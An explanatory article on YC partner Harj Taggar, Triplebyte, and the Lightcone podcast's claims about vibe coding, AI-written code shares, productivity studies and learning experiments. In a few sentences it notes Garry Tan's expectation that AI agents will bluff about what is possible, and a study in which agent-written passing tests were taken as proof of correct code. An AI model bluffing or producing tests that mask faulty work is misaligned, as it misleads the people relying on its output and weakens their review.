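# Harj Taggar on AI coding, vibe coding and the future of software engineers

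## Harj Taggar, Triplebyte and the Lightcone podcast

Harj Taggar is a managing partner at Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley startup accelerator that invests in very young companies and advises them for a few months in groups called batches. He is also one of the four hosts of YC's podcast, Lightcone. Between two stints at YC, he founded and ran Triplebyte, a company that tested software engineers for employers. During 2025, he and his co-hosts discussed on the show startups whose code is mostly written by AI models, what engineers will still need to know, and how to hire them. As an investor, Taggar has a financial interest in the answers, but he had also spent several years interviewing engineers for a living.

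### From law to programming

Taggar finished a law degree at Oxford in 2006, according to Y Combinator's *Harj Taggar* page. His parents, who had immigrated to Britain from rural Punjab, worked as machine operators in a factory and wanted him to have a safe corporate career, according to Melwani's *Harj Taggar* (2012). Programming did not look safe because, around 2000, most people in Britain expected programming jobs to move to Indian outsourcing firms and software engineers' hourly value to fall, as Taggar told the podcaster Laurence Bradford in *Studying Law to Building Startups in Silicon Valley with Harj Taggar* (2017). That forecast proved wrong over the next fifteen years.

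At Oxford, he and his cousin Kulveer built a website where students could buy and sell things, using a college email address as proof of identity. He finished his degree, skipped the vocational training he needed to become a lawyer, and took the site to Y Combinator (YC) in 2007. Within three weeks of arriving, the founders had dropped it for a new idea, Auctomatic, which YC's *Auctomatic* page describes as a system for managing sales on eBay, Amazon and similar sites. Patrick Collison, who later co-founded the payments company Stripe, joined as chief technology officer. The Canadian company Live Current Media bought Auctomatic in 2008, for $5 million according to The Next Web.

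Taggar told Bradford that YC had never before funded founders without a technical background. It accepted the pair on condition that one of them learn to program, and Taggar did. It is hard to say how much of Auctomatic he wrote, because in the same interview he describes Collison as the technical member of the team. He kept programming, and by 2012 he was building small web tools for his own use. He told Melwani that everything you make leaves you a better programmer. He also said it was a mistake to have pursued a prestigious law career when he could have been building technical skills.

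YC hired him in 2010 as its first partner who was not one of its founders. His official job was to run business development, but Ohanian (2010) wrote in *Welcome Harj* that he would also select and advise startups. Advising became his main work. In an early interview with The Next Web, he described looking after 45 companies and about 110 founders at once. He also said he saw programmers fail by building something because the technology interested them, when nobody else wanted it. He left in 2014 to start Triplebyte and returned to YC in 2020. Y Combinator credits him with advising more than 1,000 companies over 17 batches.

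### How Triplebyte tested engineers

Taggar founded Triplebyte in 2015 with Ammon Bartram and Guillaume Luccisano, two engineers whose careers had suggested the idea. Neither had an impressive résumé, and both struggled to find work in Silicon Valley until they were hired by Justin.tv, a startup that could not compete for candidates with the best résumés. They later scaled another startup, Socialcam, to 100 million users. The founders concluded that employers relied on credentials because they had no time to test everybody, and that a company that did the testing could find the people employers were missing.

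The process Taggar described to Bradford began with an online test of multiple-choice questions about short pieces of code. The founders calibrated the test by giving it to friends they knew to be good engineers and to a random sample of people from Craigslist, then checking that the friends did better. About a fifth of those who finished the test went on to a video interview of just over two hours. There they solved programming problems for an engineer who knew nothing about their education or past jobs and graded them on several criteria.

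Triplebyte then used the interviews to improve the test. In its first month it interviewed 300 people who had passed, without looking at their scores, and afterwards compared the scores with their interview grades. The scores predicted the grades. The company kept the most predictive questions, replaced the rest and repeated the process. Taggar described this as getting better at predicting who is a good engineer, but the data he described only showed that the test predicted performance in Triplebyte's own interview. He gave Bradford no figures on how the people the company placed did in their jobs.

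To produce those grades, the founders at first did the interviews themselves, all day, every day, thousands in total. They then built up a team of about 100 contracted engineers, paid per completed interview, as Taggar recalled in Lightcone's *Vibe Coding Is The Future* (5 March 2025). The interviewers used software that Triplebyte had written to capture as much as possible of what a candidate did. Each interview therefore added to a store of labelled data, which is examples with a human judgment attached, from which a machine-learning model can learn to make the judgment itself. Triplebyte could not run models on its data until about the third or fourth year, Taggar said in Lightcone's *Startups Ideas You Can Now Build With AI* (2025), but it had used simpler statistics to match test questions to interview grades much earlier.

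The last step was to match people with employers. Taggar told Bradford that he and his co-founders had found no single scale from bad engineers to great ones. Some people write well-designed code slowly, while others know a lot of academic computer science but are poor at fixing bugs under time pressure. Every employer makes trade-offs between such skills, knowingly or not, so Triplebyte had each client's engineers fill in a technical questionnaire to identify them. A candidate who was strong on algorithms would then get a list of companies that valued algorithms. Candidates typically spoke to five companies, visited three and received two offers. They skipped the companies' own technical screens, the early tests and interviews that decide who goes further. On Lightcone in 2025, Taggar summarized the method as finding a person's "max skill" and sending them to the companies that value it.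 He added that an engineer's wish to talk to users, or to avoid them, had mattered almost as much to a good match as the technical result.

### Why it stopped growing, and how it ended

Taggar says Triplebyte raised roughly $50 million; *Is there a drop in software engineer job openings, globally?* (Orosz, 2023) gives $48 million over eight years. Within a few years the company reached a revenue run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) of $20 million to $24 million. Taggar said in the May 2025 episode of Lightcone that this was very fast for a recruiting agency but did not compare with the top software startups, and that growth got harder from there. The machine-made transcript of that episode doesn't identify the speakers, but the first-person account of running Triplebyte is plainly his.

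He blamed low margins first. Triplebyte belonged to a wave of startups in the 2010s that used software to do an industry's work themselves instead of selling software to the industry. It was in effect a recruiting agency that contracted interviewers and employed recruiters to help candidates negotiate their pay. As business grew, it had to pay more people. At two hours each, the first 300 interviews alone come to 600 hours of an engineer's time. Such a company has to keep raising money to keep growing, and Taggar thought this eventually hurt most of the startups in the wave.

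His other reason was that the company was complex to run. Managing the interviewers and recruiters took up a lot of thought, but Triplebyte's survival depended on getting millions of engineers around the world onto the platform. He argued that a high-margin business is usually also simpler, which leaves its founders free to work on the product and find users.

Karat (2023), which conducts technical interviews for employers, announced in March 2023 that it was buying Triplebyte's assessment product, question library and team. Taggar had gone back to YC three years earlier, and Bartram was now chief executive. Triplebyte's recruiting business and its network of engineers would wind down by the end of the month. Karat gave no price, and Orosz wrote that the deal looked like a fire sale. Taggar's two reasons explain the flattening growth well enough, but they explain the timing less well, because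 2023 was a bad year to be selling recruitment. The same issue of Orosz's newsletter reported 9,000 new job cuts at Amazon and an apparent fall in software engineering openings in many places.

Taggar now thinks the idea for Triplebyte came before the technology it needed. In the May episode of Lightcone, he gave the example of Mercor, a hiring marketplace that could use large language models to evaluate engineers from its first day, without labelled data, and could then expand to other professions without starting again. This is a fair account of what held back Triplebyte, which had to collect labelled data through interviews, but it omits that the interviews also gave the company a record of human judgments to check its test against. A startup that skips the interviews needs another way to know that its grades are right.

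### Lightcone and its hosts

The *Lightcone Podcast* is Y Combinator's own show, listed with the tagline "Techno optimism for technical founders". Most episodes last between half an hour and an hour, and some have guests. Taggar's co-hosts are Garry Tan, Jared Friedman and Diana Hu, all partners at YC. Hu used to run engineering teams at the games company Niantic, and in 2026 YC made her a managing partner, the title Taggar holds. Tan and Taggar founded the venture fund Initialized Capital with Alexis Ohanian in 2011, and the fund led a $10 million investment in Triplebyte in 2018.

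The hosts were discussing AI and programming before the term "vibe coding" existed. In June 2024 they discussed whether people would still need to learn to code, and in October their guest was the head of Replit, a company whose AI agents build whole applications. In a 2026 episode of Lightcone, Taggar, Tan and Friedman talked with the chief executive of the database company Supabase about what happens when everyone can build software.

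Many of the companies discussed on the show belong to YC's portfolio, and the hosts are open about this. Tan began the March 2025 episode of Lightcone by saying that the four hosts had together funded companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Friedman introduced a startup whose code was almost entirely written by AI as one of his best companies. In May the hosts recommended Apriora, whose AI agents conduct screening interviews, and Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and said that YC had funded both. So when they report that startups are building faster with AI, they are describing companies that YC partly owns. They are also recruiting, since YC needs a steady supply of people who believe that now is the time to start a company, and the published description of the March episode ends with a link to apply.

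Their reports may still be true. Partners meet founders every week, so they learn things long before outsiders do, and they have invested money based on their judgment. But they choose their examples from startups they had already picked as promising, and they speak when those startups are only a few months old.

### What the hosts meant by vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post. Tan read the definition aloud at the start of the March episode of Lightcone. Under that definition, programmers give in to the vibes and "forget that the code even exists". In the strict sense, a vibe coder tells a model what they want, runs the result and does not read the code. Friedman said that when such a person finds a bug, they ignore it and tell the model to write the whole thing again, because it can write a thousand lines in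 a few seconds.

The hosts used Karpathy's phrase for any programming in which a model writes most of the code, so most of what they went on to discuss was not vibe coding in his sense. Taggar introduced a survey of founders in the current YC batch as their take on vibe coding, but by his own summary it asked which tools they used, how their work had changed and where software engineering was going. One founder, whose answer Friedman read out with approval, said "I just think and review," and so had not forgotten that the code existed. Tan reported from the same survey that the models were terrible at debugging, so people still had to work out what the code was doing.

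The difference matters for the episode's boldest claim, Tan's statement that this is now "the dominant way to code". The claim was plausible in March 2025 if it meant that YC startups were using AI to write code, but it went well beyond the founders' answers if it meant that professionals were shipping code nobody had read. The survey's best-known number does not show which reading is right, because it measures how much of a codebase AI generated, not whether anyone read it.

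The programmer Simon Willison had objected to the loose usage within weeks of Karpathy's post, and he restated the distinction in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026). He uses "vibe coding" to mean making software without looking at the code at all, perhaps without knowing how to program. He is happy with that for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" in software for other people. He uses "agentic engineering" to mean professionals using coding agents while still applying what they know about security, maintenance and performance. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run tests and correct their own work.

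But by May 2026, Willison had found the two overlapping in his own work. Coding agents had become reliable enough that he no longer reviewed every line they wrote, even for production systems. If he asked for a simple web endpoint that queries a database, with tests and documentation, he expected it to be right and did not check. He compared this to using another team's service at a large company, where an engineer reads the documentation and looks at the code only when something breaks. The comparison bothered him because a coding agent, unlike a team of people, has no reputation to lose. He also worried that each time unreviewed code worked, he became more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't. This is one programmer's account of his own habits. Still, he had distinguished the two more carefully than the Lightcone hosts did, and a year later he was leaving code unread himself, using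 25 years of experience to judge which code probably didn't need review.

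## How much of their code YC startups said AI wrote

In its survey of founders, YC asked those in the Winter 2025 batch to estimate what percentage of their codebase was AI-generated, and one quarter said more than 95%. This is the best-known number from the March 2025 episode of Lightcone. Jared Friedman, not Taggar, gave the figure, and he called it "an insane statistic".

Friedman took the question to mean how many of the characters in the codebase a person had typed and how many a model had generated, excluding imported libraries, which are ready-made code from elsewhere. This was his own interpretation, so some founders may have counted differently. For example, if a model wrote a function and a founder then rewrote half of it, it isn't obvious how to count the result.

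He added that YC had not funded a crowd of nontechnical founders. He said all of them could have built their products from scratch, and a year earlier would have done so. Taggar had made a similar point about the founder who said he just thinks and reviews, describing him as an extremely capable programmer whose previous company had made tools for developers. "All" was a slight exaggeration, since Tan pointed out, and Friedman agreed, that one or two founders were so young that they had learned to code in the past two years, with AI tools always at hand.

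The number is weak evidence about the whole batch, because the founders were estimating and the hosts gave neither the number of replies nor the rest of the distribution. TIMEWELL's analysis of YC's public directory lists 166 companies in the Winter 2025 batch. A quarter would be about 41 companies if each gave one reply, but only 10 if there were 40 replies. The average share of code written by AI could have been anywhere from about 24%, if the other three quarters of founders had used no AI, to about 96%, if they had all answered 95%.

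The founders were also an unusual group. By June 2025, YC was accepting 0.8% of applicants, and 90% of the companies in its next batch worked in AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (2025). People who start AI companies probably use AI tools more than most programmers do. Their codebases were very new, and a company with ten years of hand-written code could adopt the same habits and still have a low AI-generated share for a long time. The survey does support the claim that by early 2025, some capable programmers were letting models write nearly all of a new product's code.

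### How the claim changed in the press

Within a day, journalists and aggregators had started to drop the qualifications. The headline of TechCrunch's *A quarter of startups in Y Combinator's current cohort have codebases* described those codebases as almost entirely AI-generated, presenting the founders' estimates as fact. The estimates excluded imported libraries, but Techmeme's *YC partner Jared Friedman says ~25% of the W25 batch have 95%* (2025) said they excluded "code written to import libraries", which is usually a few lines at the top of a file.

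Headlines then began to leave out that the figure applied to only about a quarter of the companies. The headline of TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan* (2025) said that language models had generated 95% of the batch's code, although the summary underneath correctly applied this to about 25% of the companies. Two weeks later, the subheading of LeadDev's *95% AI-written code?* (2025) said that YC startups were "launching with 95% AI-written code", although the article's first sentence limited the claim to a quarter of them.

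By then a CNBC report, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, had also credited Tan with saying that AI had written 95% of the code at about a quarter of the startups. Tan concluded that founders no longer needed a team of 50 or 100 engineers and that their capital would last much longer, according to LeadDev. That may be true, but the survey only covered who typed the code and didn't measure how many people a company needs.

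### Later figures and what they count

YC co-founder Paul Graham (2026) wrote in April that he asks the startups in each batch what percentage of their code AI writes, and that the answer passed 75% "at least a year ago, maybe two". This would put YC startups at about 75% or more around the time of the Winter 2025 survey, which fits with a quarter of them being above 95%. But these are also founders' estimates, and Graham didn't say whether 75% was an average or just his impression of the answers. At a 2026 YC event for young founders, more than half of the coders surveyed in the audience said they almost entirely used agents, the law firm Fredrikson (2026) reported, but that doesn't show how much of their code AI wrote.

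Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers approve this code, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), so it is not vibe coding in the strict sense. Although Google's figure covers only new code, it is more comparable to YC's than it looks, because nearly all of a young startup's code is new. Despite the high share, 404 Media (2026) reported that Google employees were sharing memes about how bad AI was at coding and how it made their jobs harder.

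Semafor added that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year. Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. Like Friedman's figure, this is a share of people above a threshold, so it can't be compared directly with Google's 75%.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has explained its counting in more detail. It reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. That figure is a share of lines merged to production, while its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

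Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, AI's share of the company's code was in the low single digits. Weeks later, a quarter of the surveyed YC founders said AI wrote more than 95% of theirs, and according to Diana Hu, most founders in the batch were using an Anthropic model. Some of this gap may come from how the code was counted, since Anthropic includes only the lines it can trace to Claude, while founders could include anything they remembered pasting from a chatbot. Still, the gap suggests that the startups were having AI write far more of their code than even a leading AI company was, perhaps because they had no old code to protect.

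One figure from public code is much lower. In February 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes of any size) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The count covers only one of many AI tools, so AI's total share must have been higher. But GitHub hosts a vast number of ordinary projects, and the average programmer on it probably used AI far less than a YC founder did.

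### Why a share of code is not a gain in speed

Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 40% of the time needed to build a product. The other 60% goes on deciding what to build, finding bugs, reviewing changes and talking to users. If a model writes all the code instantly, the other 60% still takes just as long, so the whole job gets done 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, making a fraction *p* of the work instant speeds up the whole by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *p*).

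The 40% may be too high. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of software development, which would limit the overall speedup to about 1.3 to 1.5 times even if AI wrote the code instantly. If writing prompts and checking the results takes as long as typing the code would have, AI could generate 95% of the code with no gain in speed.

The founders' claims were far above these ceilings. Hu read out an answer in which Trainloop's founder described a 10-fold speed-up until a month before and a 100-fold speed-up since. Another founder said coding was three times as fast. In an August 2026 conversation published in Chinese as Z Potentials' *喝点VC｜YC总裁Garry Tan：不要追热点* (2026), Tan said that one person with AI agents might now be worth 400 of themselves nine months earlier.

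Under Amdahl's law, making part of a job instant speeds up the whole job 10 times only if that part was at least 90% of the work. A 100-fold speedup requires 99%, and a 400-fold speedup requires 99.75%. A founder programming alone in the first weeks of a startup might get near 90%, but it is hard to believe anyone reaches 99%. These founders were more likely describing how fast code appears on the screen, or how fast they finished certain tasks.

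The illustration is too strict in one way, because it keeps the mix of work fixed and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other 60%. People write more code when it's easier to produce, and some of the extra code is useful. Kwa (2026) tried to allow for this, giving a personal view that some of his colleagues at METR dispute. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

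Kwa used a standard economics formula in which output depends on code and everything else, weighted by how much time each took before AI. If coding took half of a researcher's time, 8 times the code multiplies the researcher's output by 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. This figure hardly changed when he varied how easily one kind of work could replace the other. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up the most important code less, and to about 2 when he also assumed that AI takes almost twice as many lines to do the same thing. Under his basic formula, multiplying output by 10 would take 100 times as much code, and multiplying it by 100 would take 10,000 times.

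### What studies of developer speed found

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025, in the same months that the hosts were discussing their survey. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Many used Cursor, the AI code editor that Hu had named as the clear favorite in the YC batch.

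Kwa later compared how much code these developers produced when AI was allowed and when it wasn't. Among the ten who had done both kinds of task, finished work had somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI allowed. So AI slowed the developers down on average, though they felt faster, and it probably increased the amount of code. This doesn't refute the YC founders, who were starting new products, while METR's developers were working on established projects they knew well. But it is a good reason not to infer speed from the amount of code or from a programmer's own impression.

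METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained the most.

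METR thinks these results are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. That is a 10-fold speed-up on a single task, so the Trainloop founder's first number isn't absurd, and the trial was missing tasks of this kind. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial could no longer show by how much.

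Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers, about how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they did their tasks 3 times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a 10-fold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. Only about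 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be keener on AI than most.

The highest measured gain is in a whole company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase (reported by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The assessment drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. The estimate measures how fast the models improve, which also depends on computing power, so a developer's speed-up could be larger or smaller.

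## What engineers will still need to know

In the March 2025 episode of Lightcone, Taggar suggested that AI may push software engineers to choose between two kinds of work as writing code becomes less important. He said they will have to ask whether they have taste and want to solve product problems, or are architects who want to solve systems problems. "Taste" is the hosts' word for the ability to tell good from bad, in a product or in code. A product engineer works close to users and both decides what to build and builds it. A systems engineer designs how the parts of the software fit together and has to foresee how they will fail as the number of users grows.

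### Taggar's two kinds of engineer

Taggar had seen this divide at Triplebyte. Above a threshold of technical ability, a good match depended largely on whether the engineer wanted to talk to users. Some engineers were happiest when they knew their users and got live feedback from them, while others found users annoying and preferred hard technical problems. That observation was about what engineers enjoyed, but he also predicts that AI will turn this preference into two separate jobs. This is plausible because both kinds of engineer used to spend much of the day writing code, and if a model does that, their jobs have less in common.

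He also wondered whether fast coding still mattered. He had always considered it part of being a great engineer, but said this view might be outdated now that models write code quickly. When Friedman later asked how he would test engineers today, he said speed might still be worth testing, with a much higher bar.

The survey answers that the hosts read out mostly emphasized product work. Outlet's founder expected software engineers to become product engineers, and Trainloop's founder said they were now a product person and no longer an engineer. But these founders' companies were only a few months old. Their job was to find out what customers wanted, and presumably few of them had enough users to run into systems problems.

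By July 2025 the hosts were putting more weight on technical skill. In an episode summarized in BriefRead's *How to Spend Your 20s in the AI Era*, they argued that knowing the customer had mattered more before AI, because ordinary web software was easy to build. Now the technical expertise to make AI products work reliably was scarce, they said. Taggar was one of the four speakers, but it isn't clear which of them made the argument.

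Addy Osmani, who led engineering teams at Google, thinks neither of Taggar's two jobs is safe in its current form. In *The Agent-Era Career* (2026), he argues that AI will get good at any task whose answers can be checked, and he expects it to become better than people at building systems and even at understanding people. He thinks people will still be needed to choose what to build and judge whether it is good. This is close to what the hosts call taste, but it leaves little room for the architect Taggar describes. But Calvin French-Owen, who founded the data company Segment and helped create OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said as a guest in Y Combinator's *We're All Addicted To Claude Code* (2026) that he still found the models weakest at judging which architecture was right.

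### The lesson from Rails, Stripe and Twitter

The argument about AI coding reminded Taggar of an earlier one about Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Its Active Record component lets programmers use a database without writing most of the queries. When Rails came out, he recalled, critics said that people who didn't understand the internals would write slow, poor software.

Friedman asked him how those arguments had aged. Taggar's answer implied that the critics were right about scaling a company but not about starting one. He gave the examples of Stripe and the payroll company Gusto, which just wanted people who were productive with the tools. They gave candidates a laptop and three hours to build a to-do list app, while other employers set algorithm problems at a whiteboard. Both companies did extremely well, but as they grew, the bottleneck became a shortage of engineers trained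 in computer science fundamentals who could design larger systems.

Tan agreed, and said the battle over Rails had been "fought to a standstill". He thinks only speed matters in going from zero to one, when a startup builds a first product that people want, but that the architecture that gets a company there won't support a billion users. His example was Twitter, which used Rails and crashed so often that its error page, a drawing of a whale, became famous. Tan had once adopted Starling, a system Twitter used for queuing background jobs, assuming that a much bigger company must know what it was doing. Starling kept losing jobs, and he had to replace it.

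Hu gave Facebook as another example. It shipped features quickly in PHP, a language she dislikes. PHP eventually became a bottleneck, and replacing all the existing code would have cost too much, so Facebook hired systems specialists to build its own compiler, HipHop. She concluded that vibe coding suits building a first product, and that companies will need very different people afterwards. Taggar thought Facebook had handled its growth impressively. Friedman cautioned that Twitter's problem was harder, since its traffic could jump tenfold during an event like the Super Bowl.

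All four companies survived. They show that a successful startup can put off its systems problems and deal with them later, but they are not evidence about startups that bad architecture killed early, or about the far greater number that never had enough users for it to matter. Tan more or less conceded the second point when he said that you'd be lucky to get to a systems problem.

The comparison with Rails is also imperfect. Everyone who used Rails ran the same code, so thousands of programmers could find its faults and publish fixes, but code that a model writes for one startup has no other users. On the other hand, Hu's Facebook example depends on rewriting being expensive. If AI makes it cheap, a company might replace its early architecture when it needs to, without hiring people to build a compiler. In the February 2026 episode, one speaker said that coding agents couldn't yet do "the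 mega re-architectures" but could do a lot. So Taggar's systems engineers may still be necessary, but a growing company may need fewer of them than Stripe did.

### Debugging, a year later

The hosts' strongest practical reason for keeping skilled engineers was the survey's finding that AI was terrible at debugging. Friedman said he had to spell out instructions for a model as if it were a first-time programmer. This weakness was partly due to the tools of early 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were already better at debugging. Hu reported that founders were pasting bugs into ChatGPT to use these models because the popular code editors did not yet work well with them. One host predicted that the survey's finding might no longer be true in six months.

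Eleven months later, after nine days with Claude Code, Tan said it could debug background jobs that started other jobs, five levels deep, and then write a test to keep the bug from coming back. When no jobs would run at all, he watched for half an hour as the agent read through a couple of thousand lines of Rails' own code and found the cause, a setting in the wrong format. The agent had written that setting itself, so it could cause subtle bugs as well as fix them.

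The main change was that agents could run and test the code, which, as Willison noted, chatbot users had to do themselves. In early 2026, French-Owen still found differences between models, with Codex often catching bugs that Anthropic's Opus missed, for example when one request passed through several services. But the general claim that "AI is terrible at debugging" was out of date by then.

This weakens two other claims the hosts made in 2025. Tan had argued that founders who couldn't work on the code themselves would have to hire someone who could, but an agent can now do much of that work. Friedman had expected people to stop repairing code and have the model write it again instead. He was right that code would become easy to throw away, and one surveyed founder said that being less attached to it made decisions about scrapping it less biased. But regenerating everything was attractive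 largely because the models were so bad at repair, and French-Owen now describes agents as extremely persistent. His complaint is rather that they keep adding code and duplicate things that already exist.

People still have to decide whether the result is right. By April 2026, Willison was saying that the bottleneck had moved to testing, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026). Tan found that he worked much faster once tests covered all of his code, and that he rarely needed to check anything by hand. But tests only catch what somebody thought to test, and the agent often writes them too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes an earlier study in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Michael Truell, the chief executive of Cursor, has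 also warned about building on code that nobody inspects, although his company sells one of the most popular tools for generating code.

### Whether people can learn judgment without writing code

Hu thought that reading code and debugging would stay essential, because an engineer needs enough training to notice when a model's reasonable-looking answer is bad. When she asked how people who had always had AI would develop taste, Tan answered that if they don't, the startup dies. Hu argued that AI makes it easy to practice, so many engineers will be good enough, but the top 1% will still need deliberate practice. The term comes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson's research on violinists and means practice that is planned, attentive and hard. She said that Picasso could draw lifelike pictures very well before he made abstract ones.

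Tan only partly agreed. He doubted that founders have to be exceptional engineers, since many successful ones are not, but he thought technical knowledge protects them from being misled. When he worked as an interaction designer, engineers told him that a search feature for rental cars was impossible, and he explained how to build the index. He said AI agents will bluff in the same way.

Friedman was more optimistic about newcomers. The founders of Dispatch had degrees in subjects like mathematics and physics and no classical training in programming, but he said they were incredibly productive with AI. He remembered coding boot camps that tried to turn physicists into programmers and mostly failed, because learning all the syntax and libraries took too long. AI removes that obstacle. Hu agreed that such people already have the systems-thinking mind an engineer needs, so she and Friedman differ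 only on whether they can become excellent by directing and reviewing a model. Taggar asked whether classical training gives a technical founder an advantage, but didn't give his own answer.

The Lightcone Podcast's hosts argued in June 2024 that learning to code was still worthwhile because it develops taste and craftsmanship, according to a summary of *10 People + AI = Billion Dollar Company?* (2024). In February 2026 one speaker suggested that the best young people might have extraordinary taste in five years because they would launch ten times as many products. Both could be true, because they concern different kinds of taste. Launching products teaches you what users want, but it is a slow and expensive way to learn about technical problems, such as why a queue loses jobs.

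### What the learning experiments found

Experiments so far have tested understanding of code but not taste. Anthropic ran a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the Python language regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct answer if asked. All the engineers knew a quiz would follow, and they took it without AI.

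The AI group scored 50% on average and the group that coded by hand scored 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time they might have saved. The result is unfavorable to the company's own product, which makes it somewhat more believable.

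Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the full paper on the trial, identifies six patterns of use. The figures below are approximate averages.

| How the engineer used AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
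| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then had AI write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to debug and check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven people who asked only conceptual questions learned about as much as those who coded by hand, and took no longer. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more able or curious engineers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the task, so the trial didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

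Two later experiments with computer science students had similar results. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Students who used the agent built more accurate games but understood their own code much less well. Among them, novices' code was as accurate as experts', though the novices understood less of it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students three small tasks in C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code, compared with 69% for those without it. Two days later, the ChatGPT group answered 39% of questions about the work correctly, compared with 52% for the other group.

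AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in the same limited time, with or without AI. On tests taken without help, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of them had used it to explain things, and the gains faded for the few who had it write the essay. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed this and other research and found the same pattern, in which the effect on skill seems to depend on how much of the thinking learners do themselves. But no experiment has yet randomized that directly, and Fan thinks the evidence can't support a claim about whole populations.

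The best evidence on Hu's top 1% comes from competitive programming. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain in rating. Among those who had reached elite contests, there was no significant difference. At one of these contests, which bans AI, newer contestants whose signs of AI use had increased tended to be on higher-scoring teams, although this result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI keep out people who let it replace their practice. If so, the best programmers use AI and still practise hard, as Hu predicted. But Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, and the study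 can't show cause.

Together, the experiments support Friedman's claim that AI makes newcomers productive quickly and Hu's claim that productivity is not the same as understanding. They don't test Friedman's more specific idea about mathematicians and physicists. They also cover an hour or two of work, while the hosts were talking about careers.

### Who gains most, and what to study

French-Owen thinks that the more senior engineers are, the more they gain from coding agents. An agent turns a few words into finished work, which is most useful to someone who has many good ideas for changes and can tell which ones would damage the design. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) offers some support. It compared 22,953 proposed code changes from 1,719 people using AI agents on GitHub. Changes from the less experienced group received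 4.52 times as many review comments, stayed open about five times as long, and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. But beginners' work also needed more review before AI, so this doesn't show that agents widened the gap.

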